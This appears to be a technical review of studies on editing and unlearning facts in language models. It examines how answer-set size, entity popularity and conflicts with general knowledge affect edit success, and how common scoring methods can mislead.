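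Since the RMU loss contains no answers, it doesn't depend directly on answer-set size or the probability of an answer. Connections do affect it, because similar text tends to produce similar vectors. The vectors for a passage about a dangerous virus and one about a harmless relative may start out close together, and the loss's two terms then pull them towards different targets. A single arbitrary fact is hard to target because a sentence giving a stranger's birthday looks like any other sentence giving a birthday, so almost nothing but the name could distinguish the vectors to scramble.

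Researchers can also restrict unlearning to the lookup layers, or prune weights based on the curvature of the loss around them. Either way, they choose which weights to change before they know exactly which facts depend on those weights.

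## Do edits work better when a relation has few possible answers?

Edits apparently don't work much better, if at all, when a relation has few possible answers. An athlete's sport has only three possible answers in the usual dataset, yet it has been one of the harder facts to edit. In the most informative experiment so far, edits succeeded or failed depending on whether they followed a rule, while the set of possible answers barely changed. But nobody has varied the size of the answer set on its own, and the most common way of scoring edits is more lenient when the set is large.

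### The same methods on two datasets

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) asked in *Mechanistic Unlearning* whether edits hold up better when they change only the layers that do fact lookup. They ran the same methods on two datasets in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B.

One dataset was the Google DeepMind team's list of 1,567 athletes. The other was CounterFact, a set of 21,919 true facts paired with false new answers, which Meng and colleagues built to test ROME. For example, one edit changes the American football player Percy Snow's position from linebacker to goaltender.

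CounterFact is only loosely a set of open-ended facts, though it is often used as one. Its relations include citizenship, native language and even athletes' sports, all of which have limited sets of answers. *SetKE* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) classified 10,000 CounterFact facts and found that 9,376 shared both their relation and their answer with another fact. The clearer difference between the datasets is that CounterFact mixes many relations, while the athlete data has one relation with three answers.

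Guo and colleagues tried three main kinds of edit:

- *Random athletes.* They picked 16 or 64 athletes from any of the sports and gave each one of the two wrong sports at random.
- *A whole sport.* They moved every athlete in one sport to golf.
- *CounterFact.* They changed 16 or 64 facts to false answers, using only facts whose correct answer the model gave a probability above 50%. They also tried changing 64 facts in four batches of 16.

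They made all these edits by fine-tuning. The training loss rewarded the new answers, the old answers to facts outside the forget set, and ordinary text prediction. The edits differed in which weights the training could change.

### Finding the lookup layers

Weights can be chosen by their effect on the final answer. Guo and colleagues tried this with causal tracing and with attribution patching, a faster approximation of it. Both tended to pick later layers, which extract the answer, although causal tracing also picked some lookup layers in Gemma 2 9B. The team compared training these weights with training only the lookup layers, all the MLPs, randomly chosen parts, or the entire model. They kept the number of trainable weights the same for the lookup layers, the two tracing methods and the random parts.

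For the athletes, they found the lookup layers with *probes*, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's internal vectors. They trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the vectors at each layer. Accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma 7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so they took the MLPs in those layers to be the lookup stage.

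Probes were practical here because there are only three possible answers, so the 1,567 athletes give a probe around 500 examples of each sport to learn from. CounterFact's answers don't fall into a few categories, so there was no comparable classifier to train.

For CounterFact, the team instead used path patching, which disrupts a single route between two parts of a model and measures how much the output changes. They first looked for the attention heads and MLPs that directly affect how much higher the model scores the correct answer than a wrong one, and treated these as the extraction stage. Then they looked for the MLPs that most affect the answer through that stage, and treated those as the lookup stage.

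A probe shows where the answer becomes readable, while path patching shows which MLPs the answer depends on. The results for the two datasets could therefore differ partly because the team located lookup more accurately in one than in the other.

### Edits that follow a rule and edits that don't

The models did almost perfectly on the prompts used to make the edits, wherever in the model the team placed them. The results differed by location when the team turned the question into multiple choice, with football, baseball, basketball and golf as the options.

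For random athletes, only the lookup edits carried over meaningfully. The model chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often with them than with any other placement. For a whole sport, all the placements did about equally well, with the lookup edits slightly ahead.

The number of possible answers doesn't explain this contrast well, because both tasks used the same relation and athletes, with golf as the only addition. The predictability of the original facts doesn't explain it either, since an athlete's sport is close to arbitrary in both tasks. The important difference seems to be that "every basketball player now plays golf" is a rule. A model can follow it by leaving lookup unchanged and turning "basketball" into "golf" during extraction. The retain set contains no basketball players, so this change doesn't conflict with it.

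Random changes don't allow that shortcut. Suppose one baseball player moves to basketball and another moves to football, while hundreds of others stay in baseball. No single change to how the model handles "baseball" can produce this result, so the model has to learn each exception by name.

This explanation is an inference, and the two tasks also differed in the number of examples of the change given to the model. A whole sport contains about 500 athletes on average, far more than the 16 or 64 random athletes in the other task.

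Still, evidence from inside the models fits this explanation. Guo and colleagues trained new probes on athletes they hadn't edited, then applied the probes to the randomly chosen athletes whose sports they had edited. After edits guided by causal tracing, the probes could still read the old sport in early layers with almost 100% accuracy, so the model had learned to give a new answer while continuing to look up the old one. After lookup edits, the old sport was much harder to read and the new one appeared earlier. In Gemma 2 9B, however, training the entire model or all the MLPs did about as well on this test as training the lookup layers.

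Placement did matter when the team used unlearning instead of editing on a whole sport. They trained the model to stop naming basketball as the sport of basketball players, without giving it a new answer. The table shows how often the model still named the correct sport afterwards.

| Weights changed | Original prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11% |
| Entire model | 0% | 20% |
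| All MLPs | 0% | 28% |
| Attribution patching | 0% | 77% |
| Causal tracing | 20% | 85% |

Attribution patching appears to work perfectly on the original prompt, but the model still picked the correct sport in 77% of the multiple-choice questions. Changing everyone's sport to golf works more consistently, perhaps because it gives the model a new answer to learn. Unlearning only penalises the old answer, and the model can reduce that penalty through changes that are specific to one prompt.

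On CounterFact, lookup edits again carried over best to multiple-choice questions, generally did best on rewordings, and caused slightly fewer errors on neighbouring facts. Editing in batches of 16 made the edits slightly more robust. But when Guo and colleagues switched weights off instead of retraining them, they found no significant differences on rewordings or neighbouring facts. Choosing the lookup layers therefore seems to help with both datasets, and there is no sign that it helps only when a relation has few answers.

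### How much came back after retraining?

Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then tested them on the other half. For random athletes, accuracy on the held-out half reached up to 63% after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after lookup edits.

Both figures need comparing with the 33% that guessing among three sports would give. The 20% after lookup edits is therefore no evidence that any knowledge came back. It is below the guessing rate, probably because the model was still giving some of the false sports it had learned from the edits. As for the 63%, suppose the model knows a share *a* of the sports and guesses the rest:

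a + (1 − a)/3 = 0.63

This gives *a* ≈ 0.45, so knowledge of fewer than half the athletes would be enough to produce that score.

Training the entire model, all the MLPs or random parts gave results competitive with training the lookup layers, which also weakens the case for lookup editing in particular. The large gap between lookup editing and causal tracing is due more to causal tracing doing badly than to lookup editing doing well.

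After the team edited the facts for a whole sport, retraining restored accuracy to 100% for every placement. The test was too easy because retraining on half the basketball players reveals the answer for the rest, so a relearning test needs facts that are independent of each other.

On CounterFact, accuracy never rose above 7%. Guo and colleagues concluded that their test was too weak for these facts, not that editing erases facts more thoroughly when they have more possible answers. A lucky guess is also much less likely on CounterFact than on the athlete questions, where the answer is one of three sports. CounterFact's mix of relations may matter too. Every athlete question uses the same relation, so retraining on some athletes could repair an extraction step that serves them all. In CounterFact, repairing the extraction of someone's native language may do little for a question about who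 owns a product.

The team also tried a gentler attack, optimising a few artificial vectors at the end of the prompt to bring back half the old answers. This mostly failed to recover the other half. The exception was random athletes in Gemma 2 9B, where accuracy passed 60% after edits guided by causal tracing or attribution patching but stayed below 40% after lookup edits.

### Results by relation

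Athletes' sports are hard to edit even though they have few possible answers, which is evidence that a small answer set doesn't make a fact easier to change. In the 2022 MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues made 300 edits to each of 27 CounterFact relations in GPT-J, and every method they tried had difficulty changing an athlete's sport. MEMIT did better than fine-tuning and MEND on all 27 relations, but it showed a trade-off between generalisation and locality both on sports and on which company owns a product, a relation with many more possible answers.

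They also tested whether mixing relations makes edits interfere with each other. They chose four pairs of relations, such as people's citizenship and countries' official languages, and made up to 700 edits in each mixture. The relations in one pair differed in both subject type and answer type, those in another matched on both, and the other two pairs fell in between. All four mixtures scored close to the average of their two relations edited separately. How hard a relation is to edit therefore seems to depend mostly on the relation itself, at least for MEMIT and at this scale.

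A newer comparison groups relations by how subjects and answers pair up. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, built a benchmark called BAKE, which now includes results for models as recent as Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B. It has two parts:

- *Exclusive answers.* In 25 one-to-one and one-to-many relations, each answer belongs to only one subject. For example, a capital city has one country.
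- *Shared answers.* In 20 many-to-one and many-to-many relations, several subjects can have the same answer. For example, many books can have the same author.

When subjects share answers, a relation often has fewer possible answers, since there can be fewer answers than subjects. But sharing is only an indirect measure of the number of possible answers. The set of all authors, for example, is still very large. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. An edit counted as successful only if the new answer was the model's top choice.

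| Method | Efficacy, exclusive / shared | Generalisation, exclusive / shared | Locality, exclusive / shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96% / 92% | 90% / 91% | 39% / 20% |
| ROME | 99% / 98% | 93% / 94% | 54% / 64% |
| MEMIT | 98% / 99% | 93% / 86% | 60% / 72% |
| AlphaEdit | 98% / 99% | 91% / 88% | 77% / 73% |

Efficacy is nearly the same for both groups except with fine-tuning, where it is slightly lower for shared answers. Locality differs more, but in opposite directions for different methods. If sharing answers had a strong effect of its own, the methods should agree more.

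BAKE's main purpose was to test whether an edit works in reverse. If an edit makes London the capital of France, the model should also name France when asked which country has London as its capital. In Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's edits worked 98% of the time in the forward direction, but the model answered only 0.9% of the reversed questions correctly.

When several subjects share an answer, a reversed question such as "What did Kafka write?" has several correct answers, so Xu and colleagues used yes-or-no questions instead. On these, AlphaEdit scored 41% for shared answers and 30% for exclusive ones in Llama 3 8B, but 21% and 32% in GPT-2 XL, so neither type of relation is consistently easier to reverse.

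How a model learned its relations may matter more than how many possible answers they have. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, trained small models on invented families with eight relations, such as husband and daughter. Some models learned to represent each relation as a matrix that links two people's vectors, so that transposing the matrix gives the reverse relation. Edits spread correctly to reversed and dependent facts in a model with this structure, but not in one without it. Both models had learned the same kinds of relation, so the relation type alone can't have caused the difference.

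The published results of the broadest benchmark don't settle whether edits work better when a relation has few possible answers. *UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 311,000 edits covering about 2,400 relations from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. Some of these relations have quantities or dates as answers, and others have people or places, so the data could in principle be used to answer the question. However, the main results compare 25 subject areas instead of relations.

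Efficacy varied little between those areas. Generalisation was better in the natural sciences and humanities than in the social and applied sciences, and Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to the amount of training text about each area. Their generalisation test is demanding because it includes reversed questions and chains of several facts. In Llama 3.1 8B, ROME scored 51% on this test, while the unedited model scored 52%.

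### Several correct answers at once

A relation with few possible answers can still have several correct answers for the same subject. There are only a few continents, but the Roman Empire extended over more than one of them. An edit that replaces Europe with Africa in this fact has to leave Asia in place.

The SetKE study found that existing methods work badly on facts with several correct answers. In an early test on CounterFact, ROME's efficacy was 99.6% on 500 facts with little overlap and 74.3% on 500 overlapping ones. MEMIT's fell from 94.2% to 70.1%. But only 315 of the 10,000 facts in the CounterFact sample have several correct answers. Many of the 500 overlapping facts must therefore have overlapped in some other way, for example because two people had the same citizenship.

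Wei and colleagues then built a cleaner dataset, EditSet, in which every fact has at least three correct answers. After 10,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, efficacy was 75% for ROME and 61% for MEMIT. Both did worse as the number of correct answers rose from three to eight or more.

This may be because ROME's formula assigns one value to each key, and the Roman Empire has the same key whichever continent an edit is about. A second edit therefore replaces the value written by the first, unless the new value supports both answers. Wei and colleagues give a similar explanation. They found that facts with the same subject and relation depend on many of the same neurons, so editing one can overwrite the others.

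Their own method, SetKE, pairs the model's current answers with the desired ones so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, then optimises all the pairs at once. Its efficacy in GPT-2 XL was 96%. A cruder fix, writing all the new answers as one long target, raised efficacy in GPT-J from 68% to 82% for MEMIT and from 81% to 86% for ROME. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from editing the answers one at a time. These models are old and small, though, and the results may not carry over to newer ones.

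### A score that ignores the other answers

Most CounterFact results use Meng and colleagues' pairwise score, which compares the new answer's probability only with the old one's. The score therefore leaves out one answer when a relation has three possible answers, and 998 when it has a thousand.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one edit changes an athlete's sport and another changes a book's author. After each edit, the new answer is four times as probable as the old one, and every other answer is as probable as the old one.

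| | Sport, 3 possible answers | Author, 1,000 possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the new answer | 66.7% | 0.4% |
| Probability of the old answer | 16.7% | 0.1% |
| Probability of all other answers together | 16.7% | 99.5% |
| Pairwise success? | Yes | Yes |

Both edits count as fully successful, but sampling from the edited models would produce the new sport two times out of three and the new author about once in 250 tries. If a famous author were five times as probable as the old author, the model's top answer would be that famous author instead of the new one, and the edit would still count as a success.

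The bias is even clearer when an edit fails completely. Suppose the edit damages the model so badly that it ranks the possible answers at random. The new answer will still rank above the old one half the time, however many answers there are. If only the top answer counted, the same model would score 33% on sports and 0.1% on authors.

This is probably why ROME scored about 50% on all three measures after 10,000 CounterFact edits. On another dataset, zsRE, where Meng and colleagues counted only the model's top answer, 10,000 ROME edits lowered efficacy from 26% to 21% and locality from 27% to 0.9%. The datasets differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a model can clearly score 50% on a pairwise measure even when editing has ruined it. Fine-tuning scored 99% on pairwise efficacy, although the edited model could no longer write normal text.

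The size of the probability gap can reveal the problem. *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports the gap's size for a benchmark called RaKE. RaKE compares editing a fact's object with editing its relation, but it doesn't compare one relation with another. For example, it includes questions about which city is Lyon's twin and about how Lyon and another city are related.

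When the team fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to give new objects, the pairwise success rate was 99% on the edited prompts, with an average gap of 92 percentage points. On prompts that asked for the relation, the edits had barely changed the answers, with an average gap of only 0.12 points, but the success rate was still 97%.

The pairwise score is less misleading when an edit makes the new answer nearly certain. ROME's average gap on the edited prompts in GPT-2 XL was 98 points, which leaves almost no probability for any other answer. MEMIT succeeded on 80% of rewordings by the pairwise score, but the average gap was only 26 points. A large answer set could therefore inflate the score most on rewordings.

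The score can also make locality look better than it is when there are many possible answers. It counts locality as preserved if a neighbouring subject's old answer stays more probable than the *edit's* new answer. If an edit that moves one baseball player to basketball also damages the model's knowledge of another baseball player, the model can switch to only two wrong sports, and one of them is basketball. If an edit damages a fact about a book's author, the model can switch to hundreds of other wrong answers, and most of them won't affect the score. Athletes' sports may therefore have looked unusually difficult in the MEMIT comparison partly because more of the damage to them showed up in the score.

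Counting only the model's top answer, as BAKE does, removes most of this bias but introduces a smaller one in the other direction, because a guess is more likely to be right when there are few possible answers. It also doesn't suit facts with several correct answers, since only one of them can come first. The multiple-choice test used by Guo and colleagues gives every question four options, so a guess is equally likely to succeed in both datasets. But it tests whether a model can recognise an answer, which is easier than producing one. The wrong options also differ between the datasets, because the athlete questions always offer the same four sports, while a language model wrote two of the options for each CounterFact question.

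## Are facts about well-known entities easier to edit?

Facts about famous entities seem slightly easier to edit, but an edit is harder when the model already has a strong answer. The model's existing answers tend to be stronger for famous entities, so studies that look at only one of these factors can reach opposite conclusions. Results also depend on the test, because edits to popular facts look almost perfect on the original prompt but fail more often when someone rewords the question.

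### Fame and familiarity

Pan and colleagues tested whether an edit's success depends on the kind of fact. They used about 2,000 questions from RealTimeQA, a collection of news quizzes, and edited two models with fine-tuning, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. They classified each question's subject as famous or obscure by its monthly Wikipedia page views. They called a fact known if the unedited model could produce the correct answer, and unknown otherwise. The table shows how often the edits succeeded.

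| Model and method | Famous / obscure entity | Known / unknown fact |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | 36% / 31% | 30% / 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT | 48% / 42% | 42% / 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit | 88% / 82% | 84% / 88% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuning | 54% / 45% | 42% / 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MEMIT | 64% / 55% | 67% / 73% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AlphaEdit | 82% / 76% | 82% / 87% |

In all six rows, edits worked better both for famous entities and for facts the model didn't already know. These results seem contradictory because a model is more likely to know facts about famous entities, so those facts should be harder to edit.

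Both patterns can hold at once if an entity's fame and the model's familiarity with a fact have separate effects on editing. Suppose half the facts are about famous entities, and the model knows 70% of those but only 30% of the others. Suppose also that fame adds 9 percentage points to the success rate and familiarity subtracts 8. The success rate would then be 5.8 points higher for famous entities than for others, and 4.4 points lower for known facts than for unknown ones. These gaps are close to the 6 and 4 points for AlphaEdit on the larger model. They are smaller than the separate effects because the model knows more of the facts about famous entities, so the two effects partly cancel.

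How popular a fact is also only weakly predicts how well a model recalls it. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 7B and found a correlation between the two of about 0.1 to 0.3 for most relations.

Pan and colleagues think models represent famous entities more clearly, and that this makes the right weights easier to find. They didn't measure how clear the representations were, and fine-tuning also worked better on famous entities, even though it doesn't compute a key for the subject. If anything, the formulas behind MEMIT and AlphaEdit suggest that common subjects should be harder to edit, because their keys are more likely to resemble the ones these methods protect.

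Repeating the edit narrowed the gap. Applying AlphaEdit five times to the larger model raised success on obscure entities from 82% to 87%, while success on famous ones stayed at 88%. Success on known facts rose less, from 84% to 86%. Many of the failures therefore seem to come from edits that were too weak rather than from facts that can't be changed.

### How far to trust these gaps

Pan and colleagues don't report group sizes or error bars. If each group contained 1,000 facts, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 3 points, so the 6-point gap for fame and the 4-point gap for familiarity would both probably be real. But if the model knew only 200 of the 2,000 facts, that threshold would be about 5 points, and the familiarity gap could be noise. The direction is the same in every row, which is somewhat reassuring, although the rows aren't independent if they reuse the same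 questions.

A bigger problem is that the results are inconsistent. An overall success rate has to lie between the highest and lowest rates of its groups. For MEMIT on the smaller model, the familiarity results put the overall rate between 67% and 73%, the fame results put it between 55% and 64%, and the results by question word put it between 75% and 93%. These ranges don't overlap, so the comparisons probably come from different subsets of questions or different runs. The gap within each comparison may still be real, but these figures aren't enough to tell whether fame or familiarity matters more.

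It's also unclear what the edits to known facts changed. Pan and colleagues describe a known fact as one for which the model can already produce "the target answer". If the edit was meant to teach that same answer, there was nothing to change, yet fine-tuning succeeded on only 30% of known facts in the larger model. Fine-tuning may have damaged the model so badly that it lost answers it once had. The fine-tuned model averaged 33% to 37% on general reasoning tests, compared with 55% after AlphaEdit. But known facts also did worse with AlphaEdit, where there was no sign of extra damage. This makes more sense if the edits were meant to replace correct answers with different ones, and only then is the familiarity gap evidence that old answers are hard to overwrite.

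### Why "which" questions did worst

The results by question word could be relevant to answer sets as well as popularity. "Which" questions had the lowest success rate, or tied for the lowest, with every method in both models. With AlphaEdit, edits succeeded on 70% of "which" questions and 79% of "why" questions in the larger model, and on 83% and 94% in the smaller one. The gap was widest for MEMIT in the larger model, where the success rates were 39% and 64%.

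Pan and colleagues suggest that a "which" question makes the model choose from a limited set of competing answers. If so, a small answer set would make editing harder. But the question word is a poor guide to the number of possible answers. "Which company owns this product?" has thousands, while "Who won the match?" may have two. The questions also came from multiple-choice quizzes, so some "which" questions may make little sense without their original options.

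A news quiz may also contain few "why" questions. With 50 "why" questions and 250 "which" questions, for example, a 9-point gap would be well within the margin of error of about 13 points. In the larger model, "why", "who" and "how" questions also have identical success rates with each method: 41% for fine-tuning, 64% for MEMIT and 79% for AlphaEdit. That would be a strange coincidence for three separate groups of questions. The results are a reason to test answer sets directly, but on their own they are weak evidence about the role of answer sets.

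### Popular facts and reworded questions

Ma and colleagues found that popular facts are harder to edit reliably. They used ROME or MEMIT to change facts from CounterFact to false answers, one at a time. They counted an edit as successful only if the new answer appeared in the text the model generated.

They measured popularity in three ways: the subject's monthly page views, the number of links it has in Wikidata, and the number of two-step Wikidata paths between the subject and the answer. They call the last measure co-occurrence, although it doesn't count how often the two appear together in text. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* uses a different measure, the number of links to the answer, to predict damage to facts nobody meant to edit.

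Editing success stayed high on the original prompts, falling only slightly as popularity rose, but it fell much further on reworded prompts. The table shows roughly how far success on popular facts fell below the average for all facts.

| Measure of popularity | ROME, rewordings | MEMIT, rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Page views of the subject | 14 points | 11 points |
| Links of the subject | 21 points | 13 points |
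| Paths between subject and answer | 9 points | 7 points |

In the main experiments with Llama 2 7B, ROME succeeded on 99.9% of original prompts and 75% of rewordings. A 21-point drop would leave it at about 54% on rewordings for the best-connected subjects. The exact size of the drops is uncertain because most CounterFact subjects get only 100 to 1,000 page views a month, so the groups of very popular subjects are probably small. The direction of the drops is more convincing because it was the same for both methods and all three measures.

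A hypothetical example shows how popularity could matter so much more for reworded prompts. Suppose that, in the scores a model converts into probabilities, the old answer leads the new one by 2 points for an obscure fact and by 6 for a popular one. Suppose also that an edit adds 10 points to the new answer on the prompt used for the edit, but only 4 on a reworded prompt. The new answer would then overtake the old one for both facts on the original prompt, but only for the obscure fact on the reworded one.

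| | New answer's lead, original prompt | New answer's lead, rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure fact | 8 | 2 |
| Popular fact | 4 | −2 |

Both edits succeed on the original prompt, which hides the difference between them. On the rewording, the model goes back to the old answer for the popular fact. The numbers are invented, but ROME does search for a value that makes the new answer likely on prompts like the original, so it can compensate for a strong old answer there. It can't do the same for wordings that weren't included in the search.

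Old answers can return after an edit. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 chat with a model about subjects related to 50 facts that MEMIT had successfully edited. The model returned to the original answer in 38% of the conversations. After one edit made Richard Dawkins the author of the novel *Misery*, the model's answers became confused when the conversation turned to his work as a biologist. ROME's success rate also fell from 99.9% to 56% when the team put text from the subject's Wikipedia page before the original prompt, even though they had removed the old answer from that text. The model gave the old answer in 26% of those tests.

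This effect depends on the kind of context. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025), MEMIT succeeded on 91% of prompts without added context. Success fell to as low as 73% when a preceding sentence contained rare words linked to one of the fact's entities, but never below 84% when the words were common. Rare words tend to point to one particular entity, which may be why they bring back the old answer more effectively. If a well-known entity is linked to more such words in the training data, more words could bring back the old answer after an edit. Neither study tested this directly, because neither broke down its results for added context by popularity.

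### When the new answer is true

The same calculation predicts the opposite result when an edit inserts a *true* fact. The more often a model has seen that fact in training, the more strongly it already favors the new answer, so a smaller edit should be enough.

In *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025) inserted true medical facts from a clinical knowledge graph and found that frequently mentioned facts were slightly easier to edit. They measured frequency by counting how many documents in PubMed, a large collection of biomedical literature, mentioned both the subject and the answer. Frequency hardly mattered on the original prompts, where ROME succeeded on 98.0% of facts with fewer than 10 shared documents and 98.7% of those with at least 1,000. On reworded prompts, its success rate was 68% for the first group and 73% for the second.

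The most frequent group had only 210 test facts, so its rate is uncertain by about 6 points either way. But ROME scored almost exactly the same on the 1,103 facts with 100 to 999 shared documents, and a 4-point difference is more than chance would usually produce in a group that large. The other four methods also generalised slightly better for frequent facts.

Yi and colleagues point out that many of the rare facts have several correct answers, as when one disease has many associated conditions. This may explain part of the gap, because existing methods perform poorly on such facts and a model that gives a different correct answer still fails the test. The gap also existed in the biomedical model BioMedLM before editing, and editing with ROME reduced it. BioMedLM was 23% less accurate, in relative terms, on the rarest facts than on the most frequent ones before the edits, and 16% less accurate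 afterward.

These results are therefore compatible with those of Ma and colleagues. An entity's popularity can help an edit that agrees with the training data and hinder one that contradicts it. This might also explain why edits about famous entities worked better in the RealTimeQA experiment, if those edits mostly inserted true answers. But if so, edits to known facts should also have worked better, and they worked worse.

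### How often the model saw the old answer

Ideally, a test of whether the old answer's strength matters would count how often the model saw that answer in training. Page views and links only approximate this count. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) made the count possible by training small models on English Wikipedia and labelling every entity mention they could identify, including indirect ones such as "the team". The number of passages that mentioned both subject and answer was a better predictor than page views of which facts a model could recall.

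They then changed facts in the prompt without changing the weights. For example, they gave the model the sentence "The capital of France is Rome" and then asked it to complete "The capital of France is". The change worked if the model answered "Rome". For each question, they tried up to 50 false answers of the right type, all of which appeared with the subject somewhere in the training data.

The 1-billion-parameter model adopted the new answer more often when it had seen the subject together with the original answer in only 1 to 10 training steps, compared with facts where it had done so in at least 100. This fits the idea that a strong old answer is harder to change. The test has an advantage over ROME and MEMIT because a sentence in the prompt pushes about equally hard on every fact. ROME and MEMIT calculate a separate change for each fact, so they can push harder where the old answer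 is strong.

Gottesman and colleagues also repeated the test on checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. At an early checkpoint, the model accepted 58% to 78% of the changes, depending on the group. After about one pass through the data, it was much more resistant where the associations were strong. The subjects and their fame were the same throughout, so fame alone can't explain the change. Other things the model learned in the meantime, perhaps including how much to rely on its prompt, wouldn't easily explain why strongly associated facts became so much more resistant than weakly associated ones.

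Facts that had switched between correct and incorrect more often across checkpoints were also easier to change in the final model. For such facts, the old answer probably scores only slightly higher than the alternatives.

The model adopted the new answer more readily when that answer had rarely appeared with the subject in its training data. If the old and new answers simply competed on how strongly each was associated with the subject, familiar new answers should have been easier to insert. Perhaps the model had already learned a different relation between the two entities, which interfered with the false one. For example, if its training data often describes Paris and Rome as twin cities, the model may be less likely to adopt Rome as the capital of France. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and changes to the weights may also behave differently from changes in the prompt.

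### Repeating the new answer

Repetition in the text used for editing seems to help. In Wu, Wang and colleagues' DocTER benchmark, the editor receives an invented news article instead of a fact triple. One article reports that Lyon's twin city is Manila. Methods generally did better when more sentences in the article mentioned both the subject and the new answer.

The "frequency" in this result is a count of sentences in the editing text. It doesn't measure how often the model saw the old fact in training or how famous the subject is, so a claim about an obscure town could have a higher frequency than one about Paris.

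Even if the result is about repetition, its explanation differs between methods. Fine-tuning trains the model on the new answer more times. Putting the article in the prompt gives the model more chances to pick up the answer. MEMIT can't use an article directly, so Wu and colleagues first had to extract fact triples from it. In Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT succeeded on 96% of facts with the correct triples, but on only 24% with triples that ChatGPT extracted and 20% with triples from a conventional extraction tool. Repeating a fact gives the extractor more chances to find it, so MEMIT could do better on repeated facts even if they were no easier to edit.

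DocTER also uses the lenient pairwise score. Fine-tuning on the articles scored 52% in Llama 3.1 8B, close to the 50% expected by chance.

### The entity, the old answer and the test

Some facts are probably harder to change to something false because the model's original answer is strong, which is the best-supported explanation. It explains the results of changing facts in the prompt, including how those results shifted during training, and it probably explains why edits to popular facts have trouble with rewordings. The lower success on known facts also supports it, if those edits did replace correct answers.

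Testing edits on their original prompts hides this resistance when nearly every edit succeeds, as with ROME. A pairwise score, which compares the probabilities of the old and new answers, can also distort the results because some edits count as successful before anyone makes them. Ma and colleagues found that unedited Llama 2 7B gave the old answer no higher probability than the new one for about 16% of CounterFact facts. Models recall obscure facts less reliably, so counting these edits as successes probably makes obscure facts look easier to edit than they are.

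That leaves little evidence that an entity's fame itself matters. The main evidence is the advantage for famous entities in the RealTimeQA results, but those results are hard to reconcile with each other, and questions about famous people may differ from other news questions in many ways. A better test would compare facts that a model knows equally well about famous and obscure subjects. It could also compare two facts about one famous person, one of which the model knows better, such as Prince's profession and the name of one of his lesser-known siblings.

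None of these experiments separated arbitrary facts from structured ones, and popularity could easily distort such a comparison. If stronger old answers are harder to change, Einstein's birthday should be harder to edit than an obscure person's, although both are equally arbitrary. A study that compared celebrities' birthdays with the languages of little-known villages could conclude that arbitrary facts are harder to edit, when it had only shown that frequently repeated facts are.

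## Is an edit harder when it conflicts with the model's general knowledge?

An edit seems to be harder when it conflicts with the model's general knowledge, although with some models and methods the effect is too small to detect. A bigger problem is that after a successful edit, the model gives the new answer but often gets the facts that follow from it wrong.

### Why structured facts have consequences

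Suppose an edit moves the Swedish city of Malmö to Denmark. Its currency should then change from the Swedish krona to the Danish krone, and its head of government and perhaps the language its residents speak should change too. An edit that moves a stranger's birthday from May to August changes her star sign but little else.

Structured facts have more consequences because information runs both ways. For any two facts *A* and *B*,

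H(A) − H(A | B) = H(B) − H(B | A).

The left side is how many bits of information *B* provides about *A*, and the right side is how many bits *A* provides about *B*. If knowing a city's language and currency helps us predict its country, then knowing the country helps us predict them by the same amount.

After an edit to the country, these related facts might keep the model from giving the new answer. Or the model might give the new answer but keep the old related facts, and so describe a Danish city that uses Swedish money.

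### Perplexing edits

Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, tested whether answers that a model finds unlikely are harder to insert. They compared the new answer's probability before and after each edit:

perplexingness = −log P_before(new answer)

ineffectiveness = −log P_after(new answer)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 1% gives a score of 4.6, and 0.01% gives 9.2. If perplexing edits are harder, the two scores should rise together.

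The team made 2,000 edits from CounterFact in each of three models, using fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT and LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights without changing the originals. They also built a dataset, HierarchyData, from 99 chains of categories such as British Shorthair, cat, animal. Each chain provides a specific edit ("A British Shorthair is a kind of dog") and a general one ("A cat is a kind of plant"). The table shows the correlation between perplexingness and ineffectiveness, with CounterFact first and HierarchyData second.

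| Method | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.48 / 0.89 | 0.16 / 0.86 | 0.20 / 0.45 |
| LoRA | 0.24 / 0.89 | 0.32 / 0.86 | 0.20 / 0.76 |
| ROME | 0.29 / 0.17 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.06 / 0.08 |
| MEMIT | 0.64 / 0.58 | 0.49 / 0.38 | 0.08 / −0.02 |

All the correlations are statistically significant except those for ROME and MEMIT on HierarchyData in GPT-J. The correlation for ROME on CounterFact in GPT-J is significant but only 0.06, so perplexingness accounts for less than 1% of the variation in how well those edits worked. Ge and colleagues suggest that GPT-J may store such knowledge differently. It's also possible that ROME and MEMIT made nearly all the new answers so probable in GPT-J that little variation was left to explain.

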